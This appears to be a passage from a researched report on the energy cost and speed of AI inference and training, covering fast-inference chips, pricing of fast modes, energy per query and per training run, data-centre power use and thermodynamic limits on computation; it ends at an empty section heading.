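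Better software has recovered some of the lost time. A GPU normally runs a model as thousands of small programs, and starting and stopping each one takes time. TileRT, an inference program for NVIDIA chips, combines them into one large program that stays on the chip and overlaps reading, arithmetic and communication. In SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, InferenceX, it ran GLM-5 at 494 tokens per second on eight B200s. The best conventional software reached 136 at the same 8-bit precision, and 256 with 4-bit weights. Much of the delay remains, because the eight chips can together read 64 TB per second, enough for about 1,500 tokens per second at 42 GB per token. TileRT can serve only one request at a time and supports only a few models.

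Other companies have replaced HBM with SRAM, a faster kind of memory that sits on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic units. Cerebras, a Californian chip maker, goes furthest by turning an entire silicon wafer into one chip, the WSE-3. It has 44 GB of SRAM that it can read at 21,000 TB per second, over 6,000 times the bandwidth of an H100. The wafer draws 25 kW. Even if all of that power went into reading memory at full speed, each bit would take 0.15 picojoules, about a thirtieth of the figure for HBM. SRAM takes less energy to read because the data travel a much shorter distance, so the chip has less wire to charge.

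A fast answer from Cerebras can still take a lot of energy. SRAM needs far more silicon per bit than HBM, and a wafer's 44 GB is less than a sixth of the memory on a current NVIDIA chip. Cerebras therefore spreads Llama 3 70B over four wafers, which together draw 100 kW. If one user got 2,500 tokens per second from this system, each token would use 40 joules. Only one wafer works on a given token at a time, so the operator would need at least four requests in progress to keep all the wafers busy, which would cut the energy per token to 10 joules. Each request's stored context also takes up scarce SRAM.

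Larger models need many more wafers. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek V4, with 1.6 trillion weights, occupies 24 Cerebras machines. A customer could buy five racks of NVIDIA's GB300, each with 20 TB of memory, for the same money. The next generation of chips will not ease this problem, because SRAM cells have almost stopped getting smaller. The WSE-3 holds only 10% more memory than its predecessor, despite a more advanced manufacturing process.

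NVIDIA's own SRAM-based system, the Groq 3 LPX, spreads 128 GB over 256 chips and is designed to reduce the delay per hop. Before the model runs, a compiler plans every transfer between chips down to the clock cycle, so the chips don't have to exchange signals to check whether data are ready or which link is free. They also start sending a result as soon as its first 320 bytes are ready. NVIDIA reports that Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B with a context of 100,000 tokens, and almost the same speed with 10,000. If each pass through the model produces one token, a pass takes 0.29 milliseconds. With 60 layers and four exchanges in each, that would be 1.2 microseconds per exchange, including the arithmetic. Erdil's simple model assumes 1 microsecond for a single hop.

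Amazon's Trainium3SR uses the standard Trainium3 chip to process the prompt and a new SRAM chip to generate the answer. According to the Czech trade magazine Computertrends, Amazon says its coding model Ergo went from just over 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone to as many as 2,200 on the combined system.

The start-up Taalas builds a model's weights into the circuits of the chip, so the chip does not have to read them from memory. In February 2026, Taalas claimed a speed of about 17,000 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 8B. Each chip can run only the model it was made for, which is a serious drawback when the best models are replaced every few months.

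The table lists the highest speeds for machines that can run more than one model. "Vendor" marks figures from a company that makes or sells the system or service.

| System | Model and size | Tokens per second per user | Date | Who measured it | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq 3 LPX, coding questions | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 4,767 (median) | 2026 | NVIDIA (vendor) | – |
| Groq 3 LPX, 100,000-token context | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 3,431 (median) | 2026 | Artificial Analysis, on NVIDIA's machine | – |
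| Trainium3 with Trainium3SR | Ergo, size undisclosed | up to 2,200 | December 2026 | Amazon (vendor) | – |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, size undisclosed | up to 750 | August 2026 | OpenAI and Cerebras (vendors) | 25 kW per wafer, number undisclosed |
| Eight B200s with TileRT | GLM-5, 744 billion | 494 | August 2026 | SemiAnalysis | up to 8 kW for the chips |

The highest speeds in the table belong to a fairly small model. The GPT-5.6 Sol figure is for OpenAI's Ultrafast service, described in Cerebras's *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026). OpenAI says Ultrafast is up to 14 times faster than its standard service (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode*, 2026), which would put the standard service at about 54 tokens per second. The Ultrafast speed and the 14-fold speedup are both maxima, and the announcement didn't give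 the share of requests that reach them (Diario TI, *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol*).

### Energy per token at different speeds

The standard way to trade off speed against total output on a given machine is to change the batch size. In one configuration that Shan and colleagues tested, raising the speed per user from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. Each user got answers ten times as fast, but the machine produced a thirtieth as many tokens and served about 1/300 as many users at once. Energy per token rose thirtyfold if the chips drew the same power at both settings, or about fifteenfold if they drew half as much when lightly loaded, as the H100 does.

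Better software can greatly reduce the extra GPU time needed for faster answers. On prompts of 8,000 tokens, a GB300 system gave each of 12 users 154 tokens per second, while a system running TileRT gave its single user 340. The TileRT system processed two thirds as many tokens per GPU, so it more than doubled the speed while using about 1.5 times as much GPU time per token. At TileRT's record speed of 494 tokens per second, its eight B200 GPUs use at most 16 joules per token, based on each drawing its full 1,000 W.

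These figures cover only the chips. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* warns against comparing them with figures that divide a whole site's power budget by its output, which also include cooling and power supply losses.

Delavande and colleagues measured the energy directly, running models of up to 14 billion weights on a single H100. They varied the batch size and the timing of requests instead of setting a speed. With Llama 3.1 8B, energy per output token fell steadily as the batch grew, and writing the answer benefited more than reading the prompt. The gains were smaller than the simple calculation suggests. Energy per token, counting all the tokens the chip processed, including the padding that makes prompts equally long, levelled off at a batch of about four, at roughly 65% of its value for a single request. Writing a token with 8-bit weights often took two to three times as much energy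 as with 32-bit weights. The 8-bit weights should take less energy to read, but the software had to unpack each one before using it, and the GPU sat idle between many small operations.

The same team found a much larger effect when they changed how requests reached the server. A basic program that handled one request at a time used 0.12 watt-hours (432 joules) per request. Server software that adds new requests to the batch as they arrive cut this to about 35 joules, and spacing the requests evenly, half a second apart, cut it to 4 joules. The team credits the whole hundredfold saving to steadier batches and better use of the GPU. But the server software also combines small operations into larger ones, which probably accounts for some of the initial twelvefold drop.

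Some hardware improves speed and efficiency together. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's Jalapeño chip delivered more throughput per kilowatt than NVIDIA's systems and finished its answers 1.7 to 3.6 times as fast. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and the efficiency lead shrinks to a peak of about 1.5 times when the NVIDIA system predicts several tokens at once. The chip keeps each part of the processor close to its own share of the memory and has a separate network for combining results.

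### What AI companies charge for speed

AI companies now sell the same model at several speeds. When Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it charged six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed (Willison 2026, *Claude*). A million output tokens cost $150 instead of $25. OpenAI's programming tool Codex offered a similar deal that spring. OpenAI's *Speed* lists 1.5 times the speed for 2.5 times the credits with GPT-5.5 and for twice the credits with GPT-5.4. In each case, the price rose roughly with the square of the speed.

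These prices have since come down. By November, Anthropic's *Fast mode* listed $40 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and $80 for the larger Fable 5.2, again for up to 2.5 times the normal speed. OpenAI promises the same speedup for GPT-5.6 Sol in its *Fast mode for API Customers*. Customers don't always get the full increase. Xie and colleagues found in May that Opus 4.6 ran at about 70 tokens per second in fast mode and 40 in standard mode, which is only 1.75 times as fast.

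Electricity is a very small part of the price. Suppose a fast token takes 30 joules, about twice the upper limit for TileRT's chips, to allow for the rest of the data centre. A million tokens then take 8.3 kilowatt-hours, which cost 83 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is about 2% of what Anthropic charges for fast output from Opus 5.5. Anthropic's models may well need more energy than GLM-5, but even if they needed five times as much, electricity would be only a tenth of the price. The rest pays for the chips, which serve far fewer customers at high speed, and for profit. Xie and colleagues believe fast mode for Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's most profitable product per token.

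The supply of suitable machines also limits use of the fastest settings. OpenAI has agreed to buy 750 MW of computing capacity from Cerebras by 2028, and Cerebras has to build the machines to provide it. Sina Finance's *Cerebras首席执行官：公司难以满足OpenAI Ultrafast容量要求* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Cerebras's chief executive said demand for OpenAI's Ultrafast far exceeded the available capacity and customers faced limits on how much they could use it.

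## How much power do AI training and use take today?

At one joule per token, a 600-word answer takes about 800 joules, or 0.22 watt-hours (Wh). AI companies have published similar figures for a typical chatbot query. At that rate, a company could answer billions of queries a day with tens of megawatts (MW). But the largest AI sites now have about 1,000 MW each, and the world's data centres together draw 55,000 MW on average. Training, experiments, heavier uses of AI and ordinary computing use the rest, but companies publish too little to show how much each takes.

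### One query

*Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), written for the International Energy Agency (IEA), collects published figures for the energy used per AI query. Google measured 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to its chatbot Gemini. OpenAI gave 0.34 Wh for the average ChatGPT query, and Microsoft's researchers estimated a median of 0.34 Wh for models with more than 200 billion weights. All three figures date from 2025 and are probably too high for the same queries today. Google reported that its energy per prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025.

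Google's figure covers the AI chips, the processors and memory that support them, machines kept idle in reserve, and the site's cooling and power losses. Counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10 Wh. OpenAI's figure comes from a blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who didn't explain what it covers or how the company arrived at it.

A median is also unaffected by how much energy the most demanding queries use. If 99% of prompts use 0.24 Wh each and 1% start a long task that uses 50 Wh, the median is still 0.24 Wh, but the average is 0.74 Wh and the long tasks use about two thirds of the energy.

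Tasks of that size exist. The table adds measurements from the AI Energy Score, a public benchmark of freely available models. It also includes Spencer and Singh's estimates for agents, programs that call a model many times to complete a task. The agent estimates date from 2026 and the other figures from 2025.

| Task | Energy | Source of the figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | Google, measured | Whole site |
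| Average ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | OpenAI, method unpublished | Not stated |
| Median query, over 200 billion weights | 0.34 Wh | Microsoft, calculated | Whole site |
| Text answer, 70 billion weights | 0.05 Wh | AI Energy Score, measured | GPUs only |
| Text answer, 235 billion weights | 0.31 Wh | AI Energy Score, measured | GPUs only |
| Answer with reasoning, 70 billion weights | 7.6 Wh | AI Energy Score, measured | GPUs only |
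| Agent task without reasoning | 1.14 Wh | IEA, scaled from measurements | GPUs only |
| Agent task with reasoning | 50 Wh | IEA, scaled from measurements | GPUs only |

Most of this thousandfold range comes from the number of tokens. A reasoning model generates more of them because it writes out long working before it answers. The 70-billion-weight model in the table is a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to reason. Turning its reasoning on multiplied the energy per answer by about 150, though the weights stayed the same.

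An agent calls the model repeatedly and feeds it the results of earlier steps. Spencer and Singh assumed four to six calls for what they consider a moderate task. Without reasoning, each call uses between 0.2 and 0.3 Wh, four to six times the energy of a plain answer, because it involves more tokens. With reasoning, the task takes 50 Wh, enough to charge a phone about three times. Spencer and Singh intend these numbers only as orders of magnitude, and real agents vary widely. A programming agent can make hundreds of calls, and if it processes a million tokens at one joule each, it uses 280 Wh.

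A model's size is a poor guide to its energy use. The 235-billion-weight model is a mixture of experts that uses only 22 billion weights per token, yet it took six times as much energy as the 70-billion-weight model. It may have needed more GPUs just to hold its weights, or written longer answers. The benchmark runs every model under the same conditions to make comparisons fair, so its figures can differ a lot from those of a commercial service that has tuned its software and batch sizes.

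An energy figure depends less on which equipment it covers than on the number of tokens. In *TokenPowerBench*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues recorded the power of each part of a server with four H100s while it ran language models. The GPUs typically used just over 60% of the energy, and the processors, memory, fans and other parts used the rest. The data centre uses more energy for cooling and loses some in its power supply. Engineers express this as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total energy divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment. Spencer and Singh put the average PUE in 2025 at 1.13 for the largest cloud companies' sites and 1.38 for all data centres. Estimating a whole site's energy from a GPU-only figure therefore means multiplying by about 1.9 for a large cloud site (1.13 ÷ 0.6), or 2.3 for an average one.

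Ordinary chatbot use takes relatively little electricity. In mid-2025, ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 0.34 Wh each, they would have taken 850 megawatt-hours a day, an average of 35 MW. Spencer and Singh's higher estimate assumed 10 billion queries a day, roughly the number of internet searches worldwide, at 1 Wh each. That comes to about 3.6 terawatt-hours (TWh, a trillion watt-hours) a year, less than 1% of what data centres use. If each of those queries became a 50 Wh agent task, the total would be about 180 TWh a year for the GPUs alone. An agent can keep working while nobody is watching, so its energy use isn't limited by how many answers people can read in a day.

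### One training run

The power of a training run is the number of chips times the power per chip, times a factor for everything else on the site. Multiplying this by the duration gives the energy. Developers don't publish the training power of the leading models of 2026, so outsiders have to estimate it. Meta published enough to do the calculation for an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained on up to 16,384 H100s and released in July 2024. The training took 30.84 million chip-hours, which is 1,882 hours, or 78 days, if all the chips ran throughout.

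| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 16,384 × 700 W | 11.5 MW |
| With the rest of the servers and the network | × 1.5 | 17.2 MW |
| With cooling and power losses | × 1.14 | 19.6 MW |
| Energy over the whole run | × 1,882 hours | 37 GWh |

The factor of 1.5 comes from assuming that the GPUs take two thirds of the computing equipment's power, and 1.14 is the IEA's average PUE for the largest cloud companies' sites in 2024. The result is probably somewhat high, because the calculation uses the full 700 W for every chip the whole time.

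A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a billion watt-hours. A large nuclear reactor could supply the run's energy in about a day and a half. At OpenAI's figure of 0.34 Wh per query, the same energy would have powered ChatGPT's responses for about six weeks in mid-2025.

Meta reported 3.8e25 FLOP for the training run. Dividing this by the energy used by the chips alone gives 4.9e11 FLOP per joule, about a third of the H100's advertised 1.4e12, because the chips spent part of their time waiting for data.

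Leading developers now use far more power than this to train one model. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs exceeded 100 MW, in a 2025 white paper written with EPRI, the electricity industry's research body. At that power, a 100-day run uses 240 GWh, more than six times as much as training Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch also found that the power of leading runs had grown 2.2-fold per year. If this trend has held, the largest runs of 2026 draw over 200 MW, but nobody outside the companies has measured it.

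Each year, the computation in leading training runs grows four- to fivefold, while chips become about 1.4 times as efficient and runs become 1.26 to 1.5 times as long. Longer runs need less power because they spread the same computation over more time. Dividing the growth in computation by the other two factors gives growth in power of 1.9 to 2.8 times per year, which fits the 2.2 that Epoch found by looking at the training clusters directly. Developers can't keep making runs longer at this pace. Many already last more than 100 days, and a model that takes too long to train may be out of date when it is finished. If runs stop getting longer but computation keeps growing at the same rate, power will have to grow faster.

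These figures cover only the run that produces the model. They leave out the many smaller runs researchers do first to test algorithms and choose settings, as well as large runs that fail or never lead to a product.

### One site

A company that trains a model at 200 MW may own sites several times as large. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the three largest in operation at the start of November:

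| Site | Companies | Computing power in operation |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon and Anthropic | about 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2, near Memphis | SpaceXAI | about 946 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | about 824 MW |

For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The ranking counts the power that the computing equipment can already draw and excludes cooling. With a PUE of 1.13, the whole New Carlisle site would need almost 1,200 MW at full load. At that load, its computers would use as much energy in about 31 hours as Meta's computers used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

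The companies don't report these numbers in a standard form. Epoch AI studies satellite images, building permits and company statements, and uses models to convert what it finds into power and computing capacity. Its power figures are estimates of what a site could draw, and actual use may be much lower on a given day.

The computing capacity of the largest AI site has grown faster than the power used by training runs. Epoch AI finds that this capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it has more than tripled each year. The first site in that series, a Google site, had the computing capacity of 80,000 H100 chips. Ten months later, the New Carlisle site held the record with the equivalent of 300,000. Power use has grown more slowly because newer chips do more computation per joule.

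### All data centres

Spencer and Singh estimate that the world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 GW and just over 1.5% of global demand. The United States used 224 TWh and China 117 TWh, together about 70% of the total. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, and by 50% at those focused on AI.

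No one has metered the 485 TWh. The IEA starts from the number of servers that manufacturers ship each year and assumes how long they stay in use. For the average power of a server it uses

average power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power

It adds storage and network equipment and multiplies by the PUE for each region and type of data centre. Company reports provide a partial check. Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent company Alphabet and Meta together used about 110 TWh in 2024, but this total includes an IEA estimate for Amazon's cloud business based on that business's water use.

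In the same model, data centres had a capacity of 114 GW in 2025, about twice their average draw. Cooling equipment explains little of this gap, because the computing equipment alone had a capacity of 82 GW and used 40 GW on average, almost the same ratio.

Servers rarely run at full power all day, because demand for most services falls at night and operators keep spare servers for busy hours and breakdowns. An H100 that runs at full power 40% of the time and idles at 120 W for the rest averages 352 W, about half its rating. Even a busy chip often draws less than its rating, as the H200 did when it generated text for a single user.

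Training keeps chips busier, but their power draw fluctuates because thousands of GPUs calculate at the same time and then wait together while they exchange results. According to the IEA, the servers' load at an AI data centre repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second. The site needs enough capacity for the peaks, although its total electricity use depends on the average load.

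AI's part of the 485 TWh is less certain than the total. Spencer and Singh expect AI-focused data centres to use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. This implies that they used less than 155 TWh in 2025, which is under a third of the total and an average of less than 18 GW. Epoch's white paper estimated AI capacity in the United States at about 5 GW in 2025 and assumed that this was half of the world's. Running 10 GW at full power all year would use about 88 TWh, or 18% of the total. The IEA's figure may be higher because it covers whole data centres with large numbers of AI chips, and so may include more kinds of computing. By either estimate, most of the electricity that data centres used in 2025 went to uses other than AI.

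That share is changing quickly. For its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, the IEA used satellite images to track 93 large data centres built for AI. Their capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) says the two years ended in September 2026 and calls the quantity "inferred potential capacity". In an earlier study of 21 such sites in the United States, the IEA estimated capacity from completed floor space. If it did the same here, some of the 17 GW is in finished buildings that don't have their chips yet. If the 93 sites used 48% of their capacity, the average for all data centres, they would draw about 8 GW.

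### Training, experiments and inference

Epoch estimated in 2025 that AI's power demand was split roughly equally among training, experiments and inference. A year later, Spencer and Singh wrote that the balance had shifted decisively to inference, but they gave no percentages. Both claims could be true if inference grew fastest during that year, as the spread of agents would suggest.

Niu and colleagues put inference's share much higher, at over 90%, citing a 2019 document from Amazon's cloud business. That was three years before ChatGPT, when companies mostly trained and used fairly small models for tasks like recommending products, so the figure is poor evidence of how developers of large language models use power today.

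Text queries explain only a small part of the energy that inference may have used. If AI-focused data centres used 150 TWh in 2025 and a third of it went to inference, inference took 50 TWh, about 14 times Spencer and Singh's generous estimate for 10 billion text queries a day. With Epoch's smaller estimate of AI capacity, inference could still have taken up to 29 TWh, or eight times the estimate for text queries. The rest may have gone to long reasoning, agents, images and video, and to AI built into search engines and other services. Spencer and Singh point out that none of the companies that published energy per query has said how it divides its computing capacity between these uses.

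Training and inference have also become harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason, the model writes many attempts at a problem and the training program rewards those that succeed. Writing these attempts uses the chips in the same way as answering users, and it can take up a large part of the training run. A company would normally count that electricity as training, but someone classifying it by what the chips do would call much of it inference.

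The amount of hardware available for inference is easier to track because researchers can estimate chip sales. In November 2026, the Russian technology site iXBT reported on an Epoch study of all AI chips sold so far (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*). The chips' combined capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. Epoch defines this capacity as the number of requests the chips could serve at once, each with 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens. The measure therefore depends on memory size, memory bandwidth and the links between chips, as well as arithmetic speed.

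The power that the installed chips could draw grew by less. Their peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic rose only 2.6-fold, and newer chips do more of these operations per joule, so the power they could draw probably rose less than 2.6-fold. Much of the gain came from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the capacity for agents in mid-2026 but only half of the peak arithmetic.

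The 4.6-fold growth describes what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch checked its calculation on the language model Kimi K3, the GB300 system reached only about half of the predicted throughput. Epoch also expects growth to slow. By its measure, a GB300 chip can run eight times as many agents as an H200, but Vera Rubin can run only 2.2 times as many as a GB300.

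## How low can the energy per operation go, and does speed raise that floor?

An H100 turns about 7e-13 joules into heat for each 16-bit operation, roughly 250 million times the minimum heat that thermodynamics requires for erasing one bit. An operation erases many bits, so the true gap is smaller but still leaves a lot of room for chips to improve. Engineers can close only part of that gap if they keep building chips the way they do now.

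### Landauer's principle

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer must give off heat when it destroys information. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* illustrates the loss with addition. Both 2 + 2 and 1 + 3 make 4, so a machine that keeps only the 4 has lost the numbers it added. An AND gate, one of a chip's smallest circuits, loses information in the same way. It outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (Demaine, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) measures the loss as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of possible inputs to possible outputs. For an AND gate that is log₂(4/2), or one bit.

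Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains briefly why lost information becomes heat. The basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so the difference between a bit that was 0 and a bit that was 1 has to survive somewhere. If no other part of the memory records it, it has gone into the random motion of atoms. This raises the entropy of the surroundings by at least k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin. At temperature T, the heat released is at least

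E = kT ln 2

At 300 K, or 27 °C, this comes to 1.38e-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9e-21 joules per bit.

A colder chip has a lower minimum energy per operation. Cooling it to 77 K with liquid nitrogen would cut that minimum almost fourfold. But a refrigerator has to pump the heat to room temperature, and even an ideal one would use exactly as much energy as the colder chip saved.

The principle applies only to erasing information. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, erases nothing, because its input can always be worked out from its output. Lloyd notes that the mathematician John von Neumann was wrong when he guessed in the 1950s that every logical operation must release kT ln 2. *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time computing* (Konopik, Korten and colleagues, 2021) lists experiments that have confirmed the limit for erasure with a bead in a laser beam, an electrical circuit, tiny magnets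 and a single trapped ion.

### The limit for ordinary silicon chips

Chips today spend most of their energy on charging transistors and wires, which Landauer's principle says nothing about. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient such chips could become if engineers optimised everything for energy. They assumed 4-bit numbers, room temperature, and circuits that turn all their switching energy into heat, as today's do. The energy of one operation is then

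E = QN + CLNV²

where Q is the heat per transistor switch and N is the number of transistors that switch, each of which charges one wire. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the average length of each wire, and V is the supply voltage. Nobody knows how low these five quantities can go, so the paper gives each a range.

| Quantity | Today | Range for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Heat per switch, Q | 1e-16 to 1e-13 J | 3e-20 to 1e-18 J |
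| Switches per operation, N | about 15,000 (H100, 16-bit) | 30 to 3,000 (4-bit) |
| Wire capacitance, C | 2e-10 F per metre | 2e-11 to 2e-10 F per metre |
| Wire length, L | about 240 nm | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Supply voltage, V | about 0.7 V | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

The range for Q starts well above Landauer's limit because a transistor has to hold its state against thermal noise. (The paper prints the limit at 300 K as 4e-21 joules, which is kT without the ln 2. This doesn't affect the result, because the range comes from other studies.)

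To estimate N, Ho and colleagues started from a published design for a 4-bit multiplier, which needs 368 transistors. They rounded this down to 300 to allow for further optimisation and assumed that 10% of the transistors switch in each operation, which gives 30. At the upper end, all 300 switch, and the circuits that control the multiplier add ten times as many. Such a large overhead is consistent with the H100, which has 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock tick. Even if only a third of them are used for 16-bit operations, that is about ten times as many as a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

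The wire length follows from the size of the transistors. A current chip has about 240 nm of wire per transistor, five times the spacing between transistor gates. Ho and colleagues assumed this ratio will hold. In the industry's roadmap, the spacing shrinks only from 48 to 38 nm by 2037. Arguments based on the structure of silicon put the limit at about 2.5 nm. Multiplying 38 and 2.5 nm by five gives the range in the table.

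The formula leaves out leakage, but this would add only a few per cent to the power of a chip built with FinFETs, the transistors that chip makers moved to in the 2010s. In a FinFET, the gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon and shuts off the current far better than in older, flat transistors. With the leakage measured in one FinFET design, 80 billion transistors would lose only 0.01 W, while a chip that did 1e15 4-bit operations per second at the final limit would use about 0.2 W for switching. One estimate is that leakage could take 520 W of an H100's power, but it is for the flat type of transistor.

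Ho and colleagues drew random values from the ranges many times and calculated the efficiency for each set. The geometric mean was 4.7e15 FLOP per joule at 4-bit precision, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. They assume that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so the limit for 16-bit arithmetic is a sixteenth of this, 2.9e14. That is 207 times the H100's efficiency. At that limit, a chip as fast as the H100 would draw 3.4 W instead of 700 W.

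### Weak points in the estimate

The formula is most sensitive to the voltage, which is squared. At room temperature, a transistor's current changes by at most a factor of ten for every 60-millivolt change in gate voltage. With a 0.1 V supply, a transistor would therefore carry at most 46 times as much current when on as when off. Leakage would no longer be negligible, and Ho and colleagues say they can ignore it only if the voltage stays high enough. One study they cite finds that a multiplier uses the least energy at about 0.2 V, and another argues that practical circuits need at least 0.5 V.

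Wire capacitance may also improve less than its range allows. The range extends to a tenfold reduction, but better insulation could lower capacitance per metre by a factor of four at most, and the industry's reports show hardly any change between 2007 and 2022. If the voltage stopped at 0.5 V, the capacitance stayed where it is, and the other quantities took their middle values, an operation would use about seven times as much energy as with all five at their middle values. The remaining improvement over the H100 would then be about thirtyfold instead of 207-fold.

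The low end of the range for Q is also hard to believe. Thermal noise pushes a bit over an energy barrier E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT) per attempt. At 3e-20 joules, the barrier is about 7 kT, so one switch in 1,400 would go wrong. An H100's transistors switch about 1.5e19 times per second, if 10% of them switch on each tick. To make only one error a day, they would need a barrier of about 2.3e-19 joules, 80 times Landauer's limit. That barrier is close to the middle of the range, so this argument casts doubt only on the most optimistic results.

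More seriously, the estimate omits memory. Ho and colleagues counted only the wires inside the arithmetic unit and treated them as typical of the chip, which they acknowledge is generous. Moving a bit from HBM to the processor takes about 5e-12 joules, the same energy as 23,000 operations at their limit. Fetching a 4-bit weight takes 2e-11 joules, and the chip then does two operations with it for each user. An operator would have to batch about 47,000 users before the arithmetic used as much energy as the fetching. Language models therefore couldn't approach the limit unless engineers also made memory much more efficient, for example by keeping the weights next to the arithmetic units.

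The formula also does not contain the clock speed. Most of the improvement in the wire term comes from low voltage, which also slows the transistors. A chip close to this limit would probably have to run well below today's clock speeds and make up the difference with more transistors.

### How much of the room newer chips have used

The chips of 2026 have achieved only a small part of the 207-fold improvement. The table compares the efficiencies from the start of the report with the central estimate at the same precision.

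| Chip | Precision | FLOP per joule | Improvement left |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | 16-bit | 1.4e12 | 207 times |
| NVIDIA Rubin (2026) | 16-bit | 1.7e12 to 2.2e12 | 130 to 170 times |
| AMD MI455X (2026) | 16-bit | about 2.9e12 | about 100 times |
| NVIDIA Rubin (2026) | 4-bit | 1.5e13 to 1.9e13 | 240 to 310 times |

An improvement of 207 times is between seven and eight doublings, and at 16-bit precision the best of these chips has achieved about one. The last row shows more room for improvement than the H100 had, even though Rubin is the newer chip, because the square rule predicts a 16-fold gain from moving to 4-bit numbers and Rubin gets only about ninefold. Some of a chip's energy goes to work that doesn't shrink with the precision of its numbers, such as issuing instructions. Much of what AI companies have recently gained by lowering precision can't be repeated, because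 few bits are left to remove.

### The price of erasing a bit quickly

Landauer's limit applies only to infinitely slow erasure. The experiments that tested it took from a few hundred milliseconds to hundreds of seconds per bit, according to *Speed limit for a highly irreversible process and tight finite-time Landauer's bound* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022). In one common design, the bit is a tiny bead that rests in one of two energy wells, the left for 0 and the right for 1. The experimenter erases the bit by tilting the wells until the bead is on the left, wherever it started. The bead stays in equilibrium with its surroundings if the tilt is slow, but it lags behind if the tilt is fast, and the experimenter then has to do extra work that ends up as heat.

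For an erasure that takes a time τ and is not too abrupt, Konopik and colleagues write the total as

W(τ) = kT ln 2 + a/τ

where a is a constant that depends on the device. Halving the time doubles the second term, so speed does raise the floor. How much it does so depends on a.

Konopik and colleagues estimated the constant a for electronics from the Xeon Phi, a 60-core Intel processor. It used about 1.4e-11 joules per bit operation at 1.09 GHz, from which they calculated that a is about 2.5 kT-seconds. With that value, the second term exceeds the first when an operation takes less than about 3.6 seconds, and at a gigahertz it is billions of times larger.

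This greatly overstates what thermodynamics charges for speed. The Xeon Phi loses its CV² on every switch whether its clock is fast or slow. Slowing it to one operation per second at the same voltage would therefore bring it nowhere near Landauer's limit, although the formula with this a says that it would. Zhen, Egloff and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Bound on Energy Cost of Bit Reset in Finite Time*, provide a better guide. They proved that, for any hardware that obeys some standard assumptions, erasing a bit perfectly in a time τ takes additional work of at least

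kT/(μτ)

where μ is the rate at which the bit settles into equilibrium with its surroundings. The constant a can therefore be as small as kT/μ. A transistor switches in about 100 picoseconds, which suggests a μ of around 1e10 per second. Erasing a bit in a nanosecond would then take at least 0.1 kT of additional work, only a seventh of the Landauer limit itself.

The 1/τ rule breaks down for very fast erasure, where the cost rises more steeply. Lee and colleagues derived a bound that holds at any speed. If the bit is equally likely to start as 0 or 1 and the erasure never fails, the heat is at least

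kT (ln 2 + artanh v)

where v is ½ divided by the average number of jumps that the bit makes between its two states. In slow erasure the bit jumps back and forth many times, so v is close to 0. In the fastest erasure, a bit that starts as 1 jumps once and never returns, so v approaches 1 and the heat grows without limit. Lee and colleagues point out that useful computers need fast and reliable erasure, which is the expensive case. But the heat grows only logarithmically as v approaches 1. At v = 0.999, the total is 4.5 kT, or 6.5 times Landauer's limit, which is still far below what any chip uses.

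The lowest a that Konopik and colleagues found in an experiment was 1.1e-29 joule-seconds, for magnetic molecules at about 1 K. They suggest Planck's constant, 6.6e-34 joule-seconds, as the smallest value quantum mechanics could allow. With that value, the extra energy needed for speed would equal Landauer's limit only at about 4 trillion operations per second. No one has proposed a device that would reach that value.

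### Why parallel machines can stay near the limit

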